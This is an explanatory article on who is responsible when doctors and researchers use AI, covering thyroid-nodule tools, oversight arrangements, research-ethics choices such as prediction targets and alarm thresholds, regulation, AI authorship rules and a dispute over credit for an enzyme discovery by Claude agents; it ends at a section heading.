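# Human judgement and responsibility in AI-assisted medical research and care

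## What does it mean to be responsible for a medical decision made with AI?

Doctors and medical researchers now make many decisions after seeing the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as a probability that a patient will get worse, a mark on a scan, a draft treatment plan or a list of patients who fit a clinical trial. These decisions are called AI-assisted. Medicine has traditionally held the licensed professional who made a decision responsible for it. This is less straightforward when software supplies part of the reasoning, because the doctor may be unable to check that part and the people who built the software never meet the patient.

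*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), published in *The BMJ*, describes a hypothetical case in which an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid gland by ultrasound and judges a nodule, or small lump, to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious of cancer. If the endocrinologist follows the tool and it is wrong, the patient undergoes unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the endocrinologist overrides the tool, they have to document the disagreement, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If the tool then turns out to be right, the patient's cancer goes untreated for longer and the endocrinologist may be liable for the delay. Toro-Tobon and colleagues use the case to argue that patients cannot rely on clinicians as the failsafe for AI.

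### What the tool contributes and what the doctor decides

Most thyroid nodules are benign, but a second reading is worth having because the accuracy of an ultrasound reading depends heavily on the examiner's experience, as *Experience-dependent integration of a commercial AI system with C-TIRADS* notes. Examiners grade features such as the nodule's margins and its echogenicity (how strongly it reflects sound). A scoring system called TI-RADS converts these grades into a risk category, which guides the choice between a needle biopsy and follow-up. *Agreement, Calibration, and Exploratory Performance of AI-Based Ultrasound in Thyroid Nodule Assessment* reports that AI and human readers differ particularly on echogenicity and margins, and that even a small difference on one feature can change the score. An endocrinologist and an AI tool may therefore grade a nodule almost identically, yet one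 may recommend a biopsy and the other follow-up.

*The clinical value of artificial intelligence in assisting junior radiologists* offers some evidence of how much the flag should count. In this 2024 study of 2,296 nodules, junior radiologists made a diagnosis and then consulted an AI system. They changed 49 diagnoses from benign to malignant, 32 correctly and 17 wrongly, so about two in three changes in the direction of the thyroid case were improvements. Changes from malignant to benign were right much more often, with 161 correct and 14 wrong. An experienced endocrinologist might gain less than these juniors did, and a newer tool might mislead less often. Agreement between the AI system and senior radiologists did not guarantee a correct diagnosis, since they made the same mistake on 140 nodules, 59 of them malignant.

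Whether to biopsy this patient's nodule also depends on how bad a needless procedure would be compared with a late diagnosis, which none of these figures measures. *Optimizing Thyroid Nodule Management With Artificial Intelligence* cites a study in which up to 50% of biopsied nodules were benign, and some patients with benign nodules went on to have unnecessary thyroid surgery. The ultrasound image doesn't show a patient's preferences. One patient may find a year of watching and waiting unbearable, while another may dread surgery and accept some risk to avoid it.

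The division of labour is not entirely clear-cut, though. Whoever set the tool's threshold for "highly suspicious" has already decided how many false alarms to accept for each cancer caught. Some tools also suggest a biopsy, a follow-up interval or a referral to a surgeon. *Artificial intelligence in thyroid ultrasound*, a review of such tools, states that these suggestions are for reference only and that a licensed clinician must confirm the final decision. Confirming a suggested plan is still a different task from making one, even if the same doctor signs the decision in either case.

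### Kinds of medical AI

The thyroid tool is one of three broad kinds of medical AI that Toro-Tobon and colleagues separate by their need for governance.

Predictive risk scores use a patient's record to estimate how likely an event is. A typical one warns an emergency department that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals often build these scores themselves, and device regulators often don't review them. Diagnostic imaging tools mark or classify findings on scans, and regulators usually treat them as medical devices. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised over 1,451 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025. Large language models (LLMs) learn from text and answer questions in ordinary language. They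 are often general-purpose products that doctors have brought into the clinic, and they usually fall outside device regulation.

Conteh and colleagues list other US federal rules that still apply to AI products outside device regulation, including transparency requirements for predictive decision-support software, privacy law for health data and consumer-protection law against deceptive claims about AI. But these products do not go through the FDA's premarket review, which evaluates whether a device is safe and effective. An endocrinologist who uses an authorised imaging tool can at least point to that review, whereas a family doctor who asks a general-purpose LLM about a patient may be the first person to consider whether its answers are good enough for that use.

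### Who approves what, and when

In a *human-in-the-loop* arrangement, a person must approve each AI output before it takes effect. Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, describes such outputs as ones that a clinician supervises, validates and signs off. The thyroid case is one example. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives another from research, in which an AI system screens patients for a clinical trial against the eligibility criteria and a researcher reviews its selections in light of each patient's health, history and other medicines.

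With a *human on the loop*, the AI acts while a person monitors it and can step in. Kandikatla and Radeljić give the example of reports of non-serious side effects in a clinical trial. The system processes most reports by itself and passes to a person those it cannot handle, such as reports where the event may be serious after all or where it is unclear whether the drug caused it. This saves labour, but a serious event that the system files as minor may never reach the person.

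The output of *autonomous AI* takes effect without a person approving each case. The standard medical example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026) reports that autonomous screening tools for such eye conditions detect more than 90% of the patients who have the disease. The American health system Mass General Brigham has placed retinal cameras that send their pictures to an algorithm in some of its primary care centres. Medicine@Brown, a Brown University magazine, reports that about 20 to 30% of patients screen positive and go on to a specialist, while the rest skip the eye appointment. If no person looks at the remaining patients' pictures, the algorithm's negative result is the decision not to refer them.

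People choose the arrangement for a tool, and the same tool can be used under more than one. Kandikatla and Radeljić give retinal screening as an example where a physician should review the AI's findings to catch false positives.

Patients seem to care more about whether a doctor is involved than about the exact arrangement. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, reported from a Gallup poll that patients are more open to AI decisions than clinicians assume, but that human oversight persuades them. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, gives the figures for 5,330 American adults. About 53% would be comfortable with AI reviewing their medical images if a doctor could override it, and 52% with a doctor reviewing them with some help from AI, compared with 13% if no doctor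 were involved.

### What medical AI can do in 2026, and who uses it

AI performs about as well as specialists on narrow tasks with a right answer. The Digital Medicine Society reports 92 to 98% agreement between AI and specialist readings in radiology. It also reports that AI-supported stroke imaging doubled the rate of thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from a blocked artery, across 26 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service.

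The evidence on broader clinical reasoning is mixed. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) states that AI systems working alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. It adds that these tests, like licensing examinations, do not reflect the whole of clinical practice. The Digital Medicine Society cites results in which models score 84 to 90% on tests of medical knowledge but 45 to 69% on clinical decision-making tasks. It also warns that many systems in the published literature no longer resemble those in use, so the lower figures probably describe older models better than current ones.

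Studies of clinicians working with AI are more relevant to the thyroid case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025. Of the 87 that compared clinicians with and without AI, 76 reported a benefit from the AI. However, most of the evidence concerned diagnosis, and the studies usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than patient outcomes. They often discussed accountability but rarely tested anything about it.

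The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of US physicians use at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who are unsure what their practice offers. Much of this use is for paperwork and reading. 39% use AI to summarise research and standards of care, and only 17% use it to assist diagnosis.

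Those categories may understate AI's role in decisions. A study in *JAMA* examined OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinicians' questions. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, and 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly about treatment. Three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence, as TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* notes, though the company did not fund the study. Clinicians often asked about fields other than their own, and about 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics. Unlike the endocrinologist in the thyroid case, a surgeon asking about a heart drug may have no expert opinion to check the tool's answer against. Of the 1,007 clinicians in the provider survey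 that Thompson describes, 89% had used AI at work in the past year, but only 20% had received formal training in it.

### Four senses of "responsible"

A person can be responsible for an outcome because they caused it, had a duty to prevent it, deserve blame for it, or are legally liable for it. In everyday medicine, the same doctor is often responsible in all four senses, so there is little need to distinguish them, but the distinctions matter when AI is involved. Suppose the endocrinologist defers to the tool, the biopsy is inconclusive, a surgeon removes half of the gland, and the nodule turns out to have been a harmless cyst.

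The flag was a cause of the operation, since without it the endocrinologist would have left the nodule alone. The endocrinologist's referral, the surgeon's work and the developer's choice of threshold were causes too. Something can be a cause without having a mind or being to blame; a broken ultrasound probe could have led to the same operation. Calling the AI tool causally responsible therefore does not require a view on whether machines can be moral agents.

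Several parties have duties before anything goes wrong. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) divides the work of making sure medical AI is safe among central bodies such as the FDA, the hospital about to use the product, and the individual clinician who knows the patient, with a large share going to the clinician. The developer of the thyroid tool should have tested it properly. The hospital should have checked it on its own equipment, because performance can vary between makes of ultrasound machine. The endocrinologist had to examine the patient, weigh the tool's flag and explain the options. A hospital that never runs its check has failed in its duty even if every flag so far has been correct.

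Blame, or moral responsibility, usually requires that a person had control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Suppose the endocrinologist rechecked the images, could not explain the flag and ordered the biopsy out of caution. That doctor helped to cause a needless operation and had a duty to the patient, but it is hard to see what they did wrong. Another doctor accepts the flag without checking it, perhaps because of automation bias, the tendency to take a machine's advice over other evidence. This doctor may deserve some blame even if the nodule turns out to be cancer and the patient is grateful. Everyone from the developer onwards may also have acted reasonably, in which case no one is to blame for the harm to the patient.

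Liability is the legal question of who must pay compensation or accept a penalty. Someone can be liable without being to blame, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's mistake. The Digital Medicine Society observes that legal and professional standards still hold physicians responsible for clinical decisions, including those informed by AI. Physicians are uneasy about this. When the American Medical Association asked them to rank seven regulatory measures that would increase their trust in AI, they ranked clear liability rules highest on average. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* reports that professional bodies are still working on who should be accountable for AI that takes on clinical functions.

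The four senses are easiest to tell apart when the fault lies in how the hospital set up the tool. Suppose the hospital installed the software on a make of ultrasound machine on which no one had tested it, and the software mistakes cysts for tumours on those machines. The endocrinologist, who has no way of knowing this, reviews the images carefully and refers the patient as the software suggests. The software's error and the endocrinologist's referral both caused the operation, but it was the hospital that failed in its duty. Any blame belongs to the managers who skipped the check. The patient's lawyer may still start with the endocrinologist, whose name is on the referral.

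## Which ethical judgements does AI-assisted medical research involve, and who answers for them?

Before doctors use an AI tool to flag suspicious thyroid nodules, researchers, often engineers and statisticians, choose which scans the tool learns from, what counts as a correct answer and how suspicious a nodule must look to be flagged. Most of these choices are ethical judgements, though they can look purely technical, because they help some patients and disadvantage others. They affect every patient on whom doctors later use the tool.

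### Responsible innovation and its four demands

Funders have tried for decades to get scientists to think about such choices early. Rosemann and Zhang, in *Exploring the social, ethical, legal, and responsibility dimensions of artificial intelligence*, trace the effort to the start of the Human Genome Project in the early 1990s, when the "ethical, legal and social implications" of new science became a field of research. Some critics objected that scholars in this field worked too close to the projects they studied and sometimes legitimised them. Others thought these scholars focused on distant consequences and neglected the current politics of research. Responsible innovation emerged in the late 2000s, first in the European Union, which made it a theme of its Horizon 2020 research programme.

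*Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013) sets out four demands on researchers. Anticipation means asking what the work might lead to, including unintended uses, while the team can still change it. Reflexivity means examining one's own assumptions and interests, such as the belief that finding a disease earlier always helps. Inclusion means involving the people the work will affect, early enough for their views to influence it. Responsiveness means being able to change the work, or stop it, because of what the team has learned.

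Stilgoe and colleagues tried the framework on a British project on cooling the Earth by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The team wanted to test its equipment with a balloon, a hose and some water. The funders made the test depend on a review by an independent panel, which considered the team's plans for public consultation and its account of possible future uses as well as safety. The panel asked for more work, the funders postponed the test, and the team eventually called it off, partly because of concerns over a patent application. The test itself posed little danger, but people worried about what it would lead to, which an ordinary safety review would not have covered.

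Rosemann and Zhang report that scholars have used the approach in health research to argue for giving patients a larger part in planning studies and to show the trade-offs that health entrepreneurs face. They also cite work arguing that the approach needs significant changes outside Europe, where values and regulations differ. A more basic limit is that the four demands describe how to deliberate but not what to decide, so a team can meet all of them and still face a choice on which reasonable people disagree.

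### The question, the data and consent

Suppose a university hospital wants to build an AI system that detects early heart failure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a quick recording of the heart's electrical activity. Choosing this research question is already a value judgement, because the same money could pay for better follow-up of people already diagnosed with heart failure, or for research on a rarer disease that has no treatment.

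LLMs can now propose research questions too. In *AI can help with research, but humans must remain accountable*, Al-Hashimi and Jennings (2026) accept that the proposals come quickly and sound credible, but argue that LLMs without experimental and theoretical expertise struggle to establish whether a problem is open, valuable or worth sustained investigation. Models may well get better at establishing whether a problem is open, because that is a matter of knowledge. But reading more of the literature won't settle whether heart failure deserves funding more than back pain does.

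Next the team needs data. The hospital's own archive is convenient, but it only covers people who came to that hospital and had an ECG. If the archive contains few young women, the model will have few examples of how the disease looks in them. The team then has to decide whether to release the tool anyway, restrict it to the groups it works for, or delay it for everyone while they collect more recordings.

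Cancer genetics has the same problem. İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics*, report that the main databases of gene variants have important gaps for rare variants and under-represented populations. Better models can't fully make up for these gaps, because the framework that laboratories use to classify variants counts a computer's prediction only as "supporting" evidence, while a validated experiment can count as strong evidence. Patients from poorly studied groups may therefore get an "uncertain" result more often.

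Medical Xpress' *AI in medical research* (2023) summarises an editorial by Monica Bertagnolli, then director of the US National Cancer Institute. She argued that people have to choose the models, check that the data are relevant and complete, and look for hidden factors, such as race, that can lead a model to discriminate against some patients.

Consent is harder to get for an archive than for a new study. The patients had their ECGs for their own care, and some have since died. Writing to the rest would take a long time, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. The current version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of principles for research on people, dates from October 2024. It allows researchers to study stored data without consent if getting it is impossible or impracticable and a research ethics committee approves. Somebody has to judge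 how much trouble counts as impracticable. A commercial partner complicates consent further, since a patient who is glad to help her hospital may not want to help a company build a product. Rosemann and Zhang also warn of "data colonialism", in which outside parties use a country's health data without due respect for consent and privacy.

### What the model predicts

A model needs a target that a computer can read from a record. For the ECG study, "heart failure" could mean that a doctor entered the diagnosis, that an ultrasound scan showed a weak heart, or that the patient was later admitted to hospital. Each definition leaves out different people. The first, for example, would miss someone with a weak heart who rarely sees a doctor and has no diagnosis.

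A well-known American case shows how much can depend on this choice. Hospitals used a commercial algorithm to pick patients for extra help, such as a dedicated nurse or more frequent appointments, aiming to reach those with the greatest health needs. Insurance databases don't record need directly, so the developer trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year.

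*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined the algorithm's results at one large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that triggered automatic referral to the programme, they had about 26% more chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that closing this gap would raise the share of referred patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

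The developer had left race out of the algorithm's inputs, but this didn't prevent the problem. Changing what the algorithm was trained to predict helped much more. Obermeyer and colleagues trained one model to predict costs and another to predict active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the first model and 26.7% under the second. The researchers then worked with the developer on a target that combined health with cost, which cut their measure of the bias by 84%.

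Hospitals used a forecast of spending as if it were a measure of need, and the usual check, whether the algorithm predicted its target well, did not reveal the problem. Predicting cost had some justification, because expensive patients are often sick, insurers record costs consistently, and such programmes are partly meant to save money. Counting chronic conditions also has a flaw, since doctors can only record the illnesses of people who come to see them.

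### Where to set the threshold

As with the thyroid tool, someone has to decide how high the ECG model's score must be before it raises an alarm. Suppose the team screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, and considers two settings.

| Setting | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | People classified correctly | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 990 | 90.0% | 8.3% |
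| B | 70 | 30 | 297 | 96.7% | 19.1% |
| No alarms at all | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99.0% | – |

Setting A finds 20 more cases than B and raises 693 more false alarms. Anyone who prefers A therefore accepts about 35 extra false alarms for each extra case found.

To see what that preference involves, let M be the harm of missing a case and F the harm of a false alarm. The total harm is 10M + 990F under setting A and 30M + 297F under setting B. Setting A does less harm only if 20M is greater than 693F, so missing a case must be more than about 35 times as bad as a false alarm.

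Accuracy figures cannot settle whether it is. Overall accuracy is higher for B than for A, and higher still for a tool that never raises an alarm, because it counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Another common measure, Youden's index, is the share of sick people the tool flags plus the share of healthy people it does not flag, minus one. It is 0.80 for A and 0.67 for B. But with 99 healthy people for every sick one, this index counts a missed case as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A researcher who picks a setting by either measure has made the value judgement without stating it.

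How many follow-up tests are worth doing to find one more case depends on what the test involves. In the ECG study, the patient would have an ultrasound scan of the heart, which is safe and fairly quick, and many people would accept 35 scans to find one more case. Far fewer would accept 35 biopsies of the pancreas. In a hospital with a long waiting list for heart scans, 693 more scans would also delay other patients, who have no part in the study.

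Here, the demand for inclusion would mean letting patients and clinicians help to choose the rate. At the least, the team could publish the rate with the tool. A hospital that buys the tool could then see that the team judged finding one extra case to be worth 35 false alarms, and could ask for a different setting if it disagreed.

### The trial and the publication

Researchers often begin by running a new tool silently, without showing its results to clinicians. This protects patients from an untested tool and lets researchers measure its accuracy before it influences care. But if the ECG system gives a 50-year-old woman a very high score during this phase, the researchers have to decide whether to tell her doctor. Telling the doctor would mean acting on a tool they haven't yet shown to work, and would spoil the measurement, but if they keep quiet she may go without treatment. The team needs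 to decide before the study starts which scores, if any, it will disclose, and patients might choose a different threshold than statisticians would.

A randomised trial requires further judgements. The team can count how many cases the tool finds, which gives an answer within months, or how many people avoid hospital or death, which may take years. Finding more cases does patients no good if treatment at that stage doesn't help them. The team must also decide what the comparison group gets, whether to ask each patient for consent or only each clinic, and how much early benefit or harm would justify stopping the trial.

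When researchers publish, they decide how much to reveal about the tool's failures. Under CONSORT-AI, a 2020 set of reporting standards for trials of AI, they should state which version of the system they tested, how people worked with it, and the results of any analysis of its errors. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, they must also make negative and inconclusive results public. An overall figure for all patients can hide poor performance in one group, so choosing which groups to report separately is both an ethical and a statistical decision.

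### Who must answer under the current rules

The main international standard for clinical trials is the good clinical practice guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body of drug regulators and industry associations. ICH adopted the current version, E6(R3), in January 2025. Its general rules cover software, though it has no separate chapter on AI. The sponsor, meaning the company or institution that takes responsibility for starting and managing the trial, may hire others to do the work but keeps ultimate responsibility for it. Investigators, who run the trial at each site, may delegate tasks but must supervise them. A qualified physician or other suitable health professional has overall responsibility for participants' trial-related medical care. If an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as eligible for a trial, the investigator and the sponsor must answer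 for the mistake, just as they would if a junior colleague had made it.

The Declaration of Helsinki likewise places responsibility for protecting participants on physicians and other researchers, and never on the participants, even if they have consented. So a patient who signs a consent form that mentions AI doesn't become responsible for the risk of a badly built model.

Research ethics committees review studies on people before the studies start. Under the 2024 Declaration, a committee's members and staff must together have the training to evaluate each type of research they review, and at least one member must come from the general public. A committee reviewing the ECG study therefore needs someone who can ask why the team chose that target and that threshold.

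Many AI studies never reach such a committee, though. Under the Common Rule, which covers federally funded research in the US, work on records that researchers can't link to identifiable people generally doesn't count as research on human subjects. When committees do review a study, they aren't supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying the research, such as its effects on public policy, among the risks they weigh. A committee could approve a study behind a cost-predicting algorithm without considering which patients hospitals using it would later overlook. This is close to the opposite of what Stilgoe and colleagues mean by anticipation. Still, there is a reason for the restriction, since committees might block a great deal of research if they could reject it over imagined social effects.

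*Ethics and society review* (Bernstein et al., 2021) describes a scheme at Stanford University that required researchers seeking money from the university's AI institute to set out the risks of their work to society, and how they would reduce them, before they received the grant. All the researchers surveyed were willing to go through it again, and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project. These are the researchers' own impressions, and the survey could not show whether the changes made anyone safer.

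Drug regulators address AI more directly. In its 2024 reflection paper on AI in the life of a medicine, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) says the company applying for or holding a drug's authorisation is responsible for ensuring that its algorithms and data are fit for purpose and meet ethical standards. The EMA expects more scrutiny where a system could affect patients' safety or the agency's own decisions. It treats early drug discovery as low risk, because a poor model at that stage mostly costs the company money.

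In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA proposed a seven-step method for judging whether to trust an AI model. Companies first define the question that the model helps to answer, and then rate the risk by how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. The FDA gives the example of a drug with a life-threatening side effect, for which every participant in earlier trials stayed in hospital for a day of monitoring. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants who can go home after a dose. The decision would rely on the model alone, and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high on both counts and the company would need to provide strong evidence that the model is reliable. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten non-binding principles for AI in drug development, which include human-centred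 design and a clear statement of what each model is for.

The rules are fairly clear on who answers for a trial or a drug licence application, but much less clear on who answers for a risk score that a hospital has built itself. An analyst may have chosen the score's target and threshold without outside review. A later section covers the rules on using such tools in patient care.

### Using LLMs in ethics review

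Ethics committees are often slow, and two committees can reach different verdicts on the same study. In *Development of application-specific large language models to facilitate research ethics review*, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) propose that institutions adapt LLMs for ethics review by training them on research ethics literature and the committee's own past decisions. The model would look up current regulations. It could check an application for missing parts before the committee meets, draft a preliminary analysis, flag decisions that depart from earlier ones, and support members as they decide. People would still make the critical decisions, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues call for pilot studies before wider use.

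Some uses of AI in ethics review are hard to object to. If a consent form omits the risk of a data leak, it hardly matters whether a person or a program detects the omission. Faster review also gets useful treatments to patients sooner, and a researcher at a small hospital without a specialist ethics office might get better advice than they do now.

Using AI to check a committee's decisions for consistency is more doubtful. A model that learns from the committee's past decisions will also learn its mistakes. If the committee has always approved algorithms that predict cost, the model may flag the first objection as inconsistent. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, committees should also know local circumstances, and a model may have little information about what a community thinks of its local hospital. Applications contain confidential plans and sometimes patients' data, so the committee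 has to know where any text entered into the model goes.

The help might also weaken the review. Branda and Ciccozzi report in *The comfort of automation* that a heavy workload makes automation bias worse, while holding people accountable reduces it. An overworked committee has the most to gain from a machine-written analysis but is also the most likely to accept it without much thought. A pilot study could test for this by planting errors in the model's analyses and counting how many the members catch. The next section covers how well LLMs judge ethical problems.

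### Why journals don't accept AI as an author

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship. An author must have contributed substantially to the work, helped to write or critically revise the paper, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of it. Since 2023 the ICMJE has told journals not to list chatbots as authors, because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. Authors must disclose their use of AI and check what it produced.

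An LLM might meet the first condition, and newer models often could. LLMs are barred because they can't meet the last one. Al-Hashimi and Jennings likewise argue that even when LLMs contribute meaningfully to research, no one can hold them to account for the consequences. If the ECG paper contains invented data, the journal can question the authors and their university can discipline them, but there is no comparable way to make a model explain itself or bear a penalty.

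At least one conference has deliberately made an exception and invited papers with AI authors. David Powers, a computer scientist who attended, called the approach quite rigorous in an account on Scimex, which collects experts' comments on science news. The organisers threw out some submissions that broke the rules. A conference that sets out to study AI's abilities can risk allowing AI authors more easily than a journal whose papers influence treatment.

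Patent law takes a similar position. The patents on a drug from the company Insilico name only people as inventors, although the law firm Steptoe argues in *An AI Designed Drug Enters Phase III* that AI also played a substantial and well-documented part in the discovery. In November 2025, the US patent office issued guidance that describes AI systems as instruments that human inventors use, and applies the same standard of inventorship to AI-assisted inventions as to any other.

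Barring AI from the list of authors settles who is accountable for a paper, but not where its ideas came from. Springer Nature Communities' *GenAI and the Future of Research Writing* notes that some publishers' guidelines allow researchers to use AI to generate ideas. Even if the researchers check and reference everything, it is unclear whether they comply with plagiarism rules, because plagiarism includes using other people's ideas without acknowledgement, and the model learned from other people's work. Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes a commentary in which scientists at Northwestern and the US National Institutes of Health weigh several ways to define plagiarism in such cases and argue that plagiarism erodes trust among scientists and discourages original work.

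### The dispute over Claude's enzyme system

These questions arose in a concrete case in September 2026, when the AI company Anthropic reported in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its model Claude had found an enzyme system in viruses with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. Their genes sit beside a row of repeated DNA sequences that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

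According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed repeats. People wrote the initial instructions and did all the laboratory experiments. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the finding preliminary and said that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

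A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), first published in The New York Times, reports that the group had used Anthropic's models for the last three of those years. Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished manuscript on the enzymes. Claude's agents had also retrieved data from a 2022 experiment that his group had analysed a year earlier. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what he shared. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them.

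Mestre told CNN that he could not demonstrate that Anthropic took his work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He thought it more plausible that the search had involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* also finds no established evidence that Anthropic used his unpublished research.

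Part of the disagreement is about whether the finding was new. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described one such enzyme and the stretch of DNA next to it. Anthropic makes a narrower claim, that Claude recognised the repeats and linked them to the enzyme and a neighbouring gene as parts of one system. Mestre says that his group had made that link more than a year earlier. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told The New York Times that many in the field knew about these systems. Scientists usually credit whoever publishes first, so Mestre's unpublished work wouldn't count against Anthropic's claim, but this convention assumes that whoever publishes first worked independently of the other group.

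They also disagree about how much of the work was Claude's. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's own preprint, that the agents' session transcripts show Claude spotting the unusual repeats by reading the DNA directly. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that experts at the top of their fields had guided the agents. Both accounts could be true, since people chose the type of enzyme, supplied five examples and judged which results were worth an experiment, while an agent noticed something that nobody had told it to look for.

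The preprint's title credits AI agents with the discovery, but its listed authors are six people at Anthropic. That fits the journals' rule, and it means those six must answer for the finding if it turns out to be wrong. They can less easily answer for where the idea came from. A scientist who suspects a colleague of borrowing an idea can ask the colleague, who may remember. A transcript can show the steps by which Claude reached its result, but not whether something in the training data had predisposed it to single out those repeats. To settle that, outsiders would need the prompts and a way to check the training data, and The Irish Times notes that Anthropic's scientists did not publish their exact prompts.

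Because of the dispute, Mestre is winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other models. Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate before putting unpublished results into such tools. A medical researcher has to make the same judgement about participants' data, but the participants have no say in which chatbot the researcher uses.

### The case for wider use

None of this shows that the agents' work was poor. If Mestre is right that the enzymes are rare and the repeats hard to tell from random sequence, finding them in 21 hours was impressive, provided the search was independent. Yoon and colleagues think agents are needed because an ordinary program sorts sequences by features specified in advance, so it misses oddities nobody anticipated, while a human expert can spot them but can't read billions of sequences. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that an AI system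 using its own judgement about what was interesting was "a real shift" from the usual request to analyse a dataset.

Much of the benefit may come from routine work. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) reports that these laboratories are using AI agents for the analysis, annotation and coordination that can make a project take years. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports a more ambitious use, in which small proteins designed by Claude attached to 14 of 15 intended targets. That figure comes from Anthropic's own experiment, and a protein that attaches to its target is still far from being a medicine.

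Rare diseases provide perhaps the best ethical argument for using LLMs more. The Medical Republic's *‘Co-intelligence’ approach urged as AI reshapes medical research* reports on a May 2026 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in which an international group of researchers write that rare diseases affect up to 442 million people in total and that fewer than 3% of them have a known treatment. Each disease has too few patients to attract much investment. AI can search existing drugs for new uses across all of these diseases at once, while people check which matches make biological sense and test them. The group cites two patients, one with POEMS syndrome and one with Castleman disease, whom doctors treated successfully with unusual drug combinations found this way. Two successes can't show how often the method fails. But if no company is studying a patient's disease, nobody may search for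 a treatment without AI, and a rule that slows such research also harms patients.

The same group wants researchers to remain responsible for critical judgement and ethical oversight. They warn of "cognitive surrender", in which researchers rely on AI so heavily that they stop evaluating its output and gradually lose the skill to do so. They recommend training, which they compare to teaching people to drive within a regulated system.

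Some enthusiasts would go further and let AI run whole studies. Al-Hashimi and Jennings think this may work in narrow cases but is neither realistic nor desirable in general, though they acknowledge the enthusiasts' reply that claims about what AI cannot do tend to go out of date quickly. In the threshold example, an AI system might design a better test for heart failure, one that finds 90 cases with only 297 false alarms, and nobody would then have to choose between settings A and B. But unless the new test were perfect, it would also have a threshold, and someone would still have to decide how many healthy people to alarm for each extra case found.

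## Why do many argue that AI cannot carry an ethical judgement?

Many doctors and philosophers hold that an AI system cannot carry an ethical judgement, such as deciding how many healthy people to alarm for each extra case of disease found. Some mean that AI judges badly, because it misses something about the patient or weighs harms in a way few people would defend. Others mean that AI cannot be held responsible for a judgement, even a good one, because it has no licence to lose and does not have to face the patient at the next appointment.

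Writers on medical AI often treat these two claims as one, but they need different evidence. Tests on ethical cases, which the next section covers, can show how well a system judges, but not that it is answerable for anything. Becker's Hospital Review's *Beyond the Exam* likewise distinguishes performing like a physician from being accountable like one. The distinction also applies to people. A newly qualified doctor may judge poorly and still be answerable for the result, while a retired professor may give an excellent informal opinion without being answerable for it.

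### Answering for the decision

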